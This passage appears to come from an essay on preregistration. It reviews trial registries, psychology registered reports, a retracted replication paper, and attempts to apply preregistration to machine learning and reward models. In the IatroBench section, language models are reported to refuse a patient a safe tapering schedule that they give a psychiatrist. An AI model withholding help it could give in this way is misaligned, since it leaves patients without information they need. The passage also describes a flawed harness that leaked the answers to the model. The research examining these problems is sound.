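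All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers, yet they published only 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish one. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the documents. Goldacre and colleagues had needed between one and seven hours per trial to make that comparison. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries more a matter for the registries' overseers. *Annals* said it relied mainly on protocols, but none of its five trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol.

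Some of the editors' objections were reasonable. *Annals* argued that researchers often discover that a planned measure was poor, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT already allows any change that researchers disclose and explain. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and disclosed this in their paper. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that they lacked space for every planned outcome, but this is less persuasive because the papers added an average of more than five unplanned outcomes each.

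The letters led to a formal correction of one trial's reported outcomes. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, though it said it had planned the change before the complaints.

### The plan that changes inside the registry

Other studies have found switching less often, mostly because they count only primary outcomes. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a recent review, cites a 2009 study that found discrepancies in 46 of 147 trials (31 per cent) and a 2017 study that found them in 39 of 216 cancer trials (18 per cent). It also describes a 2024 study of stroke trials, in which papers with negative findings tended to omit planned outcomes and papers with positive findings tended to add new ones. Authors choosing outcomes by their results would produce this pattern.

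Many researchers still do not register trials in time. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* reviewed 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement and found that researchers had registered only 13 in advance. Four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registration.

Trial registries let researchers edit their entries. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* followed 122 trials and counted 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last versions of the entries, but only 9 between the last version and the paper. Researchers had good reasons to revise their plans during a pandemic, and not every change was suspect. But anyone who compared a paper only with the latest entry would have missed most of the changes. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions,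 so Goldacre and colleagues could check the entry as it stood when a trial began. A registry for preference data would also need to keep old versions, because developers often revise their instructions.

Under CONSORT 2025, authors should now report important changes made after a trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give their reasons. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials that found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items in journals that endorsed CONSORT. This may be because more careful journals are more likely to endorse it, and the replies to Goldacre and colleagues show that endorsement can commit a journal to very little.

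### Overdue results and uncollected fines

The 2007 law allows penalties, but regulators have hardly used them. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the entire registry in September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (41 per cent) on time and 2,686 (64 per cent) at all. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals, which the study did not check, but the law requires sponsors to post them on the registry.

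Companies were more likely than universities and other non-commercial sponsors to report on time, with about three times the odds after adjustment for other differences. Sponsors with many registered trials were also far more likely to report on time than those with few, perhaps because they have staff for the job. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate, with 31 per cent reported on time. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the Food and Drug Administration could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no evidence that it had imposed any.

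In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the registry. The figure in 2019 was 36 per cent, but the two counts used different rules, so the improvement may not be real. The agency had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), a law firm's note on the announcement, reports that since 2013 the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices, and had fined nobody. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters in October. Because the agency does not publicly track compliance, the Bennett Institute at Oxford does so on its own website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

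The journal editors had much weaker powers than the agency, but they used them by refusing to consider unregistered trials. Goldacre and colleagues credit that threat with driving the growth of registries. An AI conference could similarly refuse to review claims about preference data without a registration. Developers that never submit papers would be unaffected unless a law or a customer also required registration.

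A registration number would show the conference only that a plan exists. The conference would also need to assign someone to compare the plan with the paper before acceptance, perhaps using software to speed this up. Goldacre and colleagues think journals could do this with less effort than outsiders. An editor who notices a discrepancy can ask the authors to explain it, whereas an outsider has to be almost certain before writing a public letter.

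## What preregistration did in psychology

Psychologists can usually choose whether to preregister a study, and many do, whereas researchers who run clinical trials must register them. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of preregistrations on the Open Science Framework, which serves psychology and other fields, rose from 38 in 2012 to 36,675 by the end of 2019. Some journals reward preregistration with a badge on the published paper. Developers of preference data don't have to register either, so psychology is probably a better guide than medicine to what would happen if some of them started.

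### When reviewers see the plan before the results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. The 44 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap.

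The figure of 96 per cent is hard to believe by itself. In the notation used earlier for HARKing, the share of tests that should succeed is

(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)

where π is the share of true hypotheses, 1 − β the power and α the threshold. Even if every hypothesis were true, the share could only equal 1 − β, so psychologists would need a 96 per cent chance of detecting each effect they looked for. If half the hypotheses were true, with the usual threshold of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, about 43 per cent of tests would succeed. Many other combinations would also give a figure near 44 per cent, so this does not prove that registered reports are free of bias. It does suggest that many failures never reach the ordinary journals, or reach them as successes.

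Scheel and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Another possibility is that researchers use the format to test ideas they already doubt, for example by repeating famous experiments. But in the preprint of *An excess of positive results*, leaving out direct replications raised the success rate of registered reports only to 50 per cent. Researchers may still use the format for riskier new ideas, because the journal has promised to publish whatever they find.

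Another team left out registered reports to see what a dated plan does without advance review or a promise of publication. The team matched 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with 193 non-preregistered studies on similar topics, published in the same years.

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Results that supported the hypothesis | 69% | 68% |
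| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies that calculated the sample size they needed | 55% | 23% |
| Median number of participants | 216 | 116 |

The team had predicted fewer successes and smaller effects in the preregistered studies. The success rates were almost identical, and the difference in effect size could easily be due to chance. Preregistered studies had larger samples, perhaps because some preregistration forms have a field for justifying the sample size.

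This comparison is weaker evidence against preregistration than it looks. For preregistered studies, the team counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis, but for the others it counted nearly every result, including minor ones that authors had little reason to improve. That probably helps explain why the success rate for ordinary studies was 68 per cent here but 96 per cent in Scheel and colleagues' sample. Larger samples also detect more real effects, although adjusting for sample size made no difference. Still, a dated plan alone came nowhere near producing the 52-point gap. One likely reason is that authors and editors could still see the results before deciding whether to publish. A developer could likewise shelve a reward model that missed its registered limit of 10 points.

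### Plans that leave the choices open

A preregistered plan limits researchers' choices only if it is specific. Bakker and colleagues compared 53 plans written on a nearly blank form with 52 written on a form that asked 26 detailed questions, whose answers staff had checked for completeness. They listed 29 choices that a researcher could exploit and scored how firmly each plan settled them. For example, a plan scored 0 if it did not mention extreme values in the data, 1 if it mentioned them vaguely, 2 if it defined them and explained how they would be handled, and 3 if it also ruled out any other treatment.

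The median plan averaged 0.57 on the blank form and 0.81 on the detailed one, and the best plan averaged 1.47. A randomly chosen plan written on the detailed form would score higher than one written on the blank form about three times in four. The detailed form helped most where it included a direct question. For example, scores for stating what would count as a significant result rose from 0.17 to 1.08. Neither form included a question about what researchers would do if the data violated the assumptions of their statistical test, and hardly any plan addressed this.

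The scoring was harsh, since all 105 plans scored 0 for preventing HARKing because none explicitly ruled out testing other outcomes. Many researchers would think that registering a plan already implies this. The researchers also chose their own forms, and those who wanted to keep their options open may have preferred the blank one. It is more worrying that the two trained coders who read each plan counted the same number of hypotheses only 14 per cent of the time. If readers can't agree on how many predictions a plan contains, they can't check whether the paper reported them all.

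The main registry in economics makes a detailed analysis plan optional, and about half of the entries include one, so researchers can test whether the detail matters. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

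They then looked for results that were only just significant. A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if its z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above 1.96. In a narrow band around 1.96, about as many results should fall below it as above. A surplus above it suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the result was significant, which is called p-hacking, or that journals rejected results that fell just short, but the test can't distinguish between the two.

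Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration by itself was associated with a smaller surplus of results around the 5 per cent significance threshold, but the surplus was smaller in articles with an analysis plan. This is some of the best evidence that a registration's detail matters more than its date, but it is thin. It rests on 44 articles, in a type of research where they found relatively little p-hacking. They also counted a trial as preregistered if the researchers had registered it at any time before it ended, by which point some could have seen data. Only 29 articles had registered before the trial began, and a graph of their results also showed a bump near the threshold.

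The American Economic Association's journals have required a registration number for every field experiment submitted since January 2018. Yet only 35 per cent of the test results in those journals came from articles that met even the looser definition of preregistration. A conference that asked dataset builders for a registration number would also need to check the date of registration.

Brodeur and colleagues wrote their analysis plan after collecting the test results but before coding which articles were preregistered. They describe their study as exploratory because they cannot prove they had run no analyses before writing the plan.

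### Eighty-one children

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) found that researchers rarely disclosed departures from their preregistered plans. In one study that did, psychologists reported that they had mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of the planned 80. Claesen and colleagues examined every article published with a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, from February 2015 to November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans. They had to exclude four plans because they couldn't be sure which document was final, and seven because basic details were missing. Six of those seven did not describe any statistical analysis.

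Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the paper did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes affected the statistical analysis in 13 studies, the rules for excluding participants in 12 and the sample size in five.

Many of these changes were probably harmless. Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the articles' authors and changed 14 of 162 ratings after reading the replies. Some authors had followed a reviewer's suggestion, and others thought that removing duplicate internet addresses was too routine to mention. Claesen and colleagues did not judge whether any deviation altered a conclusion. They also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so a more precise plan had more chances to fail their test.

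These were among the first preregistered studies in the field, so later ones might be expected to do better. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020, which found undisclosed deviations in 65 per cent, with some improvement over the period. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (Poole, Linden and colleagues, 2025) found that only four manuscripts, 28 per cent of those checked, had followed the plan or disclosed every change. The samples are small and the fields differ, so the three figures don't show a trend, but undisclosed deviations were still common.

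Researchers may leave changes to their plans undisclosed partly out of fear. Spitzer and Mueller (2023), in *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, found that 45 per cent of researchers who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would make their study less credible. Among those who had preregistered, 17 per cent said their study had lost credibility this way. If reviewers punish people for admitting changes, some people will stop admitting them. Likewise, if a conference treated each logged revision of a dataset's instructions as a fault, researchers would soon log far fewer revisions.

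### A retracted paper about rigour

The best-known dispute over a preregistration claim concerns a paper that recommended preregistration. In November 2023, Protzko, Nosek and colleagues published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable" in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Over six years, four laboratories had run pilot studies to find new effects, confirmed 16 of them, and then repeated their own and one another's experiments with large samples. The expected effect appeared in 86 per cent of the attempts, against an average of about 50 per cent in earlier replication projects. They concluded that this justified confidence in preregistration, large samples and openness about methods. Brian Nosek directs the Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework. The center's announcement, *the reforms are working*, called the project a proof of concept.

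The paper stated that "All confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered", for the individual experiments and for the project as a whole. The critics Bak-Coleman and Devezer found no plan for the analysis behind the title. None of the registered documents mentioned comparing replicability with rigorous practices or explained how to measure replicability. The critics also thought the paper's measure was unusual in ways that could have been chosen afterwards. It counted any significant result in the predicted direction as a success, even if the effect size didn't match the first test, and it included laboratories' repeats of their own experiments.

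In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a post on the Columbia statistics blog, a computer scientist who signs as Jessica searched the project's public files. The files included analysis plans from 2018 and 2019 whose titles referred to the "decline effect", the tendency of some findings to shrink as researchers repeat them. The analysis in the first plan appeared in the paper's appendix, but the exploratory analyses in the second did not appear in the paper. The files with the main results dated from about a year later.

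The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. According to the retraction notice, as quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the paper misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, its central claim was not preregistered, and the measures and analyses were chosen "with knowledge of the data".

*Science* ran its report under a headline that included the words "We are embarrassed", and Gunter (2024) shared the report with a statistics mailing list in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. Boing Boing (2024) quotes the statement Protzko and colleagues gave to *Science*, in which they said they would correct "the inaccuracies" in a new version and consider the other criticisms while revising. They thus conceded the errors but left the substantive questions open.

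The critics did not accept that account. In the comments on *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), a later post by Jessica, one of them argued that this was more than an embarrassing mistake because the paper had obscured the study's original purpose. Jessica, who had by then reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, supported the retraction and reported finding only a handful of the preregistrations that the paper said existed for the pilot studies. Another commenter objected that a great many published papers have comparable faults and are never retracted, which is surely true.

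The 16 effects may still be real despite the retraction. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a much larger project, repeated tests of 274 published claims and succeeded with 55 per cent, so 86 per cent would still be a high rate. But the four laboratories all used the same rigorous practices, so there was no comparison group to show how much those practices contributed, regardless of what had been registered.

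This was post hoc reframing by the definition used here. The project had begun as a study of one question, and the paper presented it as a planned test of another. *An own-goal in replication science* points out that the dated files allowed outsiders to show this. The paper still passed peer review, even though it linked to the files. Someone had to read them, and the people who first did so in public had no part in the original review.

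### Having a language model compare plan and paper

Reviewers seldom make this comparison. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of reviewers for medical journals in which only 34 per cent had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. It also cites a 2025 study suggesting that very few editors and reviewers at the *PLOS* journals engage with registrations. Making the comparison is slow, as Goldacre and colleagues found with clinical trials.

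RegCheck is a free tool that uses language models to help compare papers with their preregistered plans. One of its makers, Malte Elson, had reviewed the retracted paper for *Nature Human Behaviour* and raised the lack of detail about its pilot studies. The user supplies both documents and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software splits the documents into short passages and finds those closest in meaning to each item. A language model then compares the passages and labels the item as a deviation, no deviation or too little evidence to decide. Each item is handled separately so that a mistake about the hypotheses doesn't carry over to the check of the analysis. Every verdict comes with quotations that the user can click to see in context.

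Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The plan excludes patients whose kidney function falls below 30 on a standard measure, but the paper excludes those below 45, a difference that a tired reviewer could easily miss. The tool also flags that the paper has replaced the average change in blood sugar with the share of patients who reached a target, the kind of switch estimands are meant to expose.

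Nobody has yet published a figure for RegCheck's accuracy. Cummins and colleagues say that in their informal testing it has been "generally very accurate" and has caught changes that members of their team had missed. They warn that it makes errors in both directions and advise users to check every verdict while formal evaluation continues. They plan to test it on artificial papers with planted inconsistencies, and to see whether it agrees with human readers at least as often as those readers agree with each other. The second standard could be very easy to meet, because if two people count the same number of hypotheses in a plan only 14 per cent of the time, a tool could match that rate and still be of little use.

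RegCheck lets users define the items it compares, so a reviewer could use it to check a dataset's registered target, rater pool and aggregation rule against those in the published paper. It would probably flag a change from "the preferences of British adults" to "company policy", but it could not check the paper against a target as vague as "human preferences".

### How much weight the evidence can bear

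These findings suggest that registering a dated plan does little unless the plan is specific, the paper discloses any changes to it and, ideally, someone reviews it before the results exist. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. None of the comparisons randomly assigned researchers to a way of working, so those who wrote detailed plans or chose registered reports may already have been more careful.

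The most striking result for review before results is the gap between 96 and 44 per cent. Even if the format caused most of that gap, the reviewers' advice may have contributed little, because a promise to publish would bring more failures into print even if nobody improved the plan. A journal might therefore achieve much of the benefit for preference data by agreeing to publish a dataset whether or not its reward model works.

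The case for disclosing deviations is mostly logical, since a reader who doesn't know about a change can't allow for it. Claesen and colleagues found that even readers who have the plan often struggle to work out what changed. None of these studies measured whether papers that disclose their changes are more often right.

The evidence that merely date-stamping a plan is not enough comes mainly from two studies that detected no difference, and either could have missed a modest effect. Their results are consistent with Rubin's doubt that readers need to know the original plan at all, but equally consistent with the view that most of these plans were too vague to limit what researchers did.

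Brodeur and colleagues provide direct support for detailed analysis plans but warn against assuming that requiring them would work as well. Most economists in their sample who attached a plan did so by choice. If journals required plans from everyone, authors who don't want to be held to one would also write them, and would have an incentive to keep them vague.

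## What happened when machine learning researchers preregistered

Medicine and psychology are imperfect guides to what preregistration would do for reward models, especially when a language model supplies the ratings. A psychologist or drug company that dislikes a result has to recruit more people before trying again, but a machine learning researcher can often change one setting and get a new result within minutes. Some machine learning researchers have tried preregistering their experiments, first in workshops where reviewers judged plans in advance and more recently in individual papers.

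### Workshops that accepted papers without results

João Henriques and colleagues ran a small trial of advance review in computer vision in 2019. A full pilot followed at NeurIPS 2020, one of the main machine learning conferences, and a second workshop in December 2021. The organisers disliked how the field rewards researchers for beating the best published score. *The pre-registration experiment*, their NeurIPS description of the 2020 pilot, argues that researchers leave out their failures, so other groups waste time repeating them.

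The procedure resembled a registered report. NeurIPS's *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021) sets out the rules for the second workshop. Authors first submitted a proposal of up to five pages without experimental results. If it was accepted, they ran the experiments and wrote a full paper. The organisers recommended using at most four extra pages for the results.

*NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) collects 23 full papers from the first NeurIPS workshop. Judging by the titles, at least nine deal with images, video or three-dimensional shapes, and none with human preferences. There seems to be no count of how many proposals the reviewers accepted or how many of the ideas failed. Without the number of accepted proposals, readers can't tell whether nearly everyone finished or many authors gave up when their results disappointed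 them. An outsider could work out both figures from the proposals and finished papers, which the organisers posted online. The share of ideas that failed would be worth comparing with registered reports in psychology, where the data supported the first hypothesis only 44 per cent of the time.

The second workshop included three talks on papers from the first and a panel on the earlier authors' experience. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues mention several requests to repeat the event, which they take as a sign of strong interest. But the format did not become normal practice, and in 2026 Vaccaro was still suggesting that conferences consider a separate track for preregistered studies.

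The organisers do not seem to have explained why, so these reasons are partly guesses. One is the delay before authors could start their experiments. Proposals for the 2021 workshop were due on 19 September, nearly three months before it took place, and an author who waits for reviewers before running a two-day experiment may see someone else publish first. Another is that the main conferences kept rewarding results, and a workshop paper usually does less for a career. The format also relied unusually heavily on trust because a machine learning experiment is easier to run in secret than a clinical trial, so an author could check that it worked before proposing it.

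### Six students and a two-part form

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a lighter procedure that needs no reviewers. It builds on an existing safeguard, which is to split the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Researchers normally fit several models to the training set and compare them on the validation set. They then measure the best model on the test set, which they are supposed to use only once.

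Even a researcher who follows this rule can choose a question that makes the model look good. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how far a post will spread on social media. A model can predict whether a post will get at least ten re-posts with almost 100 per cent accuracy, largely because so few posts get that many. The same model on the same data explains only about 35 per cent of the variation in the number of re-posts. Someone who tried both tasks during training could publish only the first without misusing the test set.

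The form has 14 questions in two parts. Researchers complete the first part before training any model. It covers the research question, the outcome, the inputs, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. Beforehand, they may check the data for things such as missing values, but they may not look at how the inputs relate to the outcome. They complete the second part after choosing a final model and before opening the test set. It covers the model's settings, any earlier access to the test data and any changes to the first part.

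Registering in two parts would suit a reward model well. A developer could first register the target, rater pool and aggregation rule, then train as many versions as it liked, and register the chosen version before anyone opened the test ratings. The best of twenty useless pipelines would still look good on the validation ratings, but its apparent gain should vanish on a fixed set of fresh test ratings.

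Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the preregistration form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a school survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. The interviewers had to remind several students to commit to their choices before training. One student wanted to register two versions of the problem. Another registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the average value and later decided that the most common value would be better, but used the average because it was in the plan.

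The interviewers then asked what the students would do if the test result was lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as adjusting the model and measuring it again, which could make the reported result too optimistic. Two of those three thought they should be able to keep updating the registration.

All but one of the students saw clear value in the form, and Hofman and colleagues think several might have produced biased estimates without it. That is hard to know from six people with no comparison group and with interviewers prompting them. The answers about test data are more informative, because half the students missed the form's main rule even though they had just completed it. Nobody could break the rule during the sessions, because the interviewers handed over the test data only at the end. A developer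 could copy that arrangement by having another organisation hold the test ratings.

### PREP-Eval and changes after a pilot

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a longer protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides the evaluation of an AI system into six phases. Evaluators set their goals, choose and justify their methods, and write a project plan, which they register at the end of the third phase. They then collect the data, analyse them and report their conclusions.

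Pilots come at the start of the fourth phase, after registration. If a pilot reveals a problem, evaluators may adjust the protocol as long as they document every change. This is reasonable, since the full data do not exist yet. The fifth phase is looser, because evaluators explore the full data before the planned analysis and adjust the plan if they notice unexpected patterns. They must explain any deviations in the final report but, as Rubin argued, changes prompted by the data still weaken the test. Hofman and colleagues' rule would help, because evaluators could check the data for faults without seeing which system was winning.

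Carro and colleagues made the protocol loose deliberately. Their paper, *PREP-Eval*, describes plans as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered" and lets evaluators return to an earlier phase at any time. They worry mainly about selective reporting, and point out that the largest developers publish little about why they chose particular benchmarks or whether they ran others that they left out. A registered list of benchmarks would help with that even if the analysis changed later.

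The order of the phases is awkward for preference data. Evaluators register before they settle the details of annotation in the fourth phase, although they may have considered where to recruit people in the second. A developer would need to settle the rater pool and instructions before registering, or register again after the pilot. Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six examples, including a customer service chatbot and a choice between two face recognition systems. The examples show how to use the protocol, but they don't test whether it makes evaluations more reliable.

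### IatroBench and its registered plan

Gringras (2026) registered *IatroBench* on the Open Science Framework and then departed from the plan in several ways. The study tests whether language models withhold medical information that people need. In one scenario, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days of a sedative left and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give the patient a schedule in all five graded answers, but gave one all five times when the question came from a psychiatrist.

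Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 such scenarios and collected 3,600 answers from six models. The main scorer was also Claude Opus 4.6, which followed detailed instructions to rate the harm from missing information from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Flash was a second, cheaper judge, used for comparison. The paper includes a table comparing the plan with what happened, and the most important differences are listed below.

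| Registered plan | What Gringras did |
|---|---|
| Main scorer rates all 3,600 answers | Main scorer rated 245 of them |
| Leave out data from pilots | Added 540 scores from a pilot |
| Leave out blank answers and average the scores for each scenario | Gave blank answers the worst score, 4, and analysed each answer separately |
| Compare models with more and less safety training in a statistical test | Described three patterns of behaviour |
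| Check the main scorer against physicians | Checked the second judge against physicians |

The treatment of blank answers changed one result. Gringras had predicted that every model's typical score would be above 0.5. All six models passed in Gringras's analysis, but only five did under the registered rules, because the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Eighteen of GPT-5.2's 125 scored answers were blank. Its average is 1.13 if each blank counts as a 4, and 0.64 if blanks are left out. Gringras reports both versions, but the summary table lists the prediction as supported and puts the registered result in a footnote.

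There are arguments for either rule. A blank answer leaves a patient without help, but it may be a technical fault, since nearly all the blanks had used up the maximum length allowed. Anyone combining ratings of chatbot answers would face the same choice and could easily settle on whichever rule made the result cleaner.

The check that Gringras did not run is more worrying. The plan was to revise the main scorer's instructions if its agreement with physicians fell below a set level. Two physicians rated 100 answers, but the main scorer had rated only seven of them. Its average for those seven was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are very few, and the physicians used the second judge's rubric, which is more lenient toward an answer that refers the patient elsewhere. Still, the paper's main figures depend on a scorer that may be much harsher than physicians.

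The main finding is that models withhold more from patients than from doctors, and the size of this gap also depends on the scorer. Excluding GPT-5.2, the average gap was 0.38 points with the main scorer and 0.22 with the second judge. For Claude Opus 4.6's answers, the gap was 0.65 when the model scored itself and 0.06 when the second judge scored it.

Registration did not stop any of these departures, but it gave readers a plan to check them against. Gringras lists the changes in the current version of the paper, and anyone can compare that list with the registered plan. Without the plan, readers could not have known that Gringras originally meant to leave out the blank answers. Registration was less useful against ordinary mistakes. Earlier versions of the paper compared the two scorers using ratings of different answers, and Gringras did not keep the full records for the 245 scores from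 the main run.

### Plans that researchers date themselves

Some researchers keep a dated plan in their own files instead of filing it with a registry. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, used an AI agent to test whether ideas from physics could make language models smaller. The predictions went into a public git repository, which records every change to its files. Two of the pilots were run, and their verdicts recorded, within about 15 minutes one evening.

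The project kept a catalogue of every idea it tried, and researchers could not delete the failures. A rule fixed in advance also required the project to shelve a failed idea instead of reframing it. Of the 18 studies it had finished, 17 were negative. Few research groups publish a record like that, and it suggests that Lu took the predictions seriously.

Lu also planned an automatic check that would block publication if a study had no earlier plan, but found that nobody had connected it to the system and found no evidence that it had ever run. Lu describes the timestamp as "a record, not a gate". Even that record is limited, because git lets users set dates by hand and rewrite a repository's history. A date is more convincing if someone else copied the repository at the time.

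Registering a prediction in advance also did not prevent faulty data from producing a misleading result. In one of Lu's studies, filler made up an average of 84 per cent of the text positions. One comparison between studies had passed its registered test with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation fell to 0.05 once Lu removed the filler.

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) is closer to reward modelling. Yin trained a language model to reject claims that the evidence does not support, using another model's judgments as the reward. A table shows which parts of the study were in the original plan of 1 September, which Yin added later, and which Yin interpreted after the data existed.

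The table labels the test behind the headline result as an addition from 4 or 5 September, which the summary does not mention. In this test, the prompt told the model to act on a claim without first inviting it to evaluate the claim, and training raised correct refusals from 25 to 100 per cent. Yin explains that the version with an invitation could not show the effect clearly, because the untrained model already refused correctly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Readers may suspect that this result prompted the change, and the table does not show what Yin had seen by then.

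Outsiders also cannot check the dates, because Yin keeps the records locally and says that they are "not a third-party notarization". Yin has not released the underlying ratings and did not record which models gave the final ratings. That omission matters because the automatic judge marked 56 per cent of one comparison model's answers correct, while the final raters marked 5 per cent correct.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, judged their own deviations much more strictly. They studied harnesses, their term for the prompts, settings and other software around a language model. They froze the plans for four studies between 30 September and 3 November, so preregistration was compatible with fast research, at least in their case. Each new plan could draw on the earlier studies' findings, and each study had its own test data.

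They registered the fourth plan on the Open Science Framework. It required them to record certain digital fingerprints before the first run on the replication data, but they did not. They logged the deviation and labeled all of that study's results descriptive, including those from planned analyses. This may be stricter than necessary, since the missing fingerprints might not have affected any result. But readers know how much the researchers are willing to claim, which was rarely true of the early preregistered psychology studies.

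Xu and Chen's project began after audits found a fault in an earlier experiment. The experiment had reported a gain that held up on a second set of questions, but the software had been sending the model the correct answers, and repeating the experiment with the same software had repeated the fault. In one of the new studies, they planted known faults to see how often repeating an experiment would reproduce the distortion. It did so in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess. A developer who registers a plan and then checks the result with the same faulty software could therefore get the same wrong result again.

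A record that researchers keep themselves can show which claims they regard as planned. It is most believable when it counts against them, as when Yin labels the main test an addition to the plan. But it cannot prove that they wrote the plan before seeing the results. Jha's stopping rule for comparing rater pools has the same weakness for now, because it is unpublished. A public registry would solve that problem, but not the harder one that researchers may have already run an experiment before registering it if it takes only a few minutes.

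### When another attempt costs a dollar

Vaccaro's paper on experiments with AI agents lists 31 choices that researchers could adjust until they get the result they want. Some, such as which statistical test to use, are familiar from psychology. Others are specific to language models, including the model version, the wording and order of the instructions, the output limit, and whether to try again after a refusal. Any of these model-specific choices could also affect how a language model rates answers for a preference dataset.

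These choices multiply. The 2,430 combinations in Vaccaro's anchoring experiment came from nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for extreme values:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

Adding a choice between two settings for randomness would double the total to 4,860. Experiments on language models are cheap to run and leave researchers many choices. Psychologists also have many choices, but recruiting people is expensive enough to discourage them from trying every combination. Ordinary machine learning benchmarks are cheap to run but leave fewer choices, because everyone uses the same questions and scoring.

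In a 2023 paper that Vaccaro quotes, Horton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the low cost. They doubted that preregistration had much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Presumably, anyone who questions such a result can run the experiment again.

Those prices also make it very easy to produce a false result. By the same arithmetic as for the jelly beans, 14 independent tests of an effect that does not exist have about a 51 per cent chance of at least one false success. A researcher could run all 14 in seven minutes for $14. Repeating the invented survey of British adults 14 times, with 40,000 human comparisons each time, would cost at least $560,000 at a dollar per comparison.

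Vaccaro argues that preregistration is needed more when experiments are easy to run, and compares them with reviews of published research. Researchers writing these reviews can reanalyse existing studies as often as they like with little effort, yet registering the reviews is now widely endorsed. Vaccaro also doubts that readers will check experiments themselves, since reviewers are short of time and trying many alternatives takes a lot of work.

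Vaccaro is right about the danger, but a registration date does little to prevent it when a researcher can register a prompt that has already worked. Vaccaro's template therefore requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development, and to confirm that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that people can lie on both points, but argues that a written statement at least makes lying riskier.

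Baumann and colleagues recommended registering several versions and reporting them all, which works better, especially with a rule for combining the results. This removes most of the benefit of a private search, because the versions that failed in the search will fail again in the reported results. Someone could still leave out an inconvenient prompt, but readers would see the list and could ask why a common wording was missing.

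Researchers can also test a claim on a model or data that did not exist when they wrote the plan. Xu and Chen describe a 2026 study by Thomas and colleagues that used the first eligible model released after its plan, and they call this a stronger standard than their own. Human ratings collected after the plan would serve the same purpose for a reward model trained with an AI judge.

### A registry for safety research and a journal for alignment

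Scher proposed linking a registry to a journal in the forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, but listed so many drawbacks that the post concludes it doesn't seem like a very good idea.

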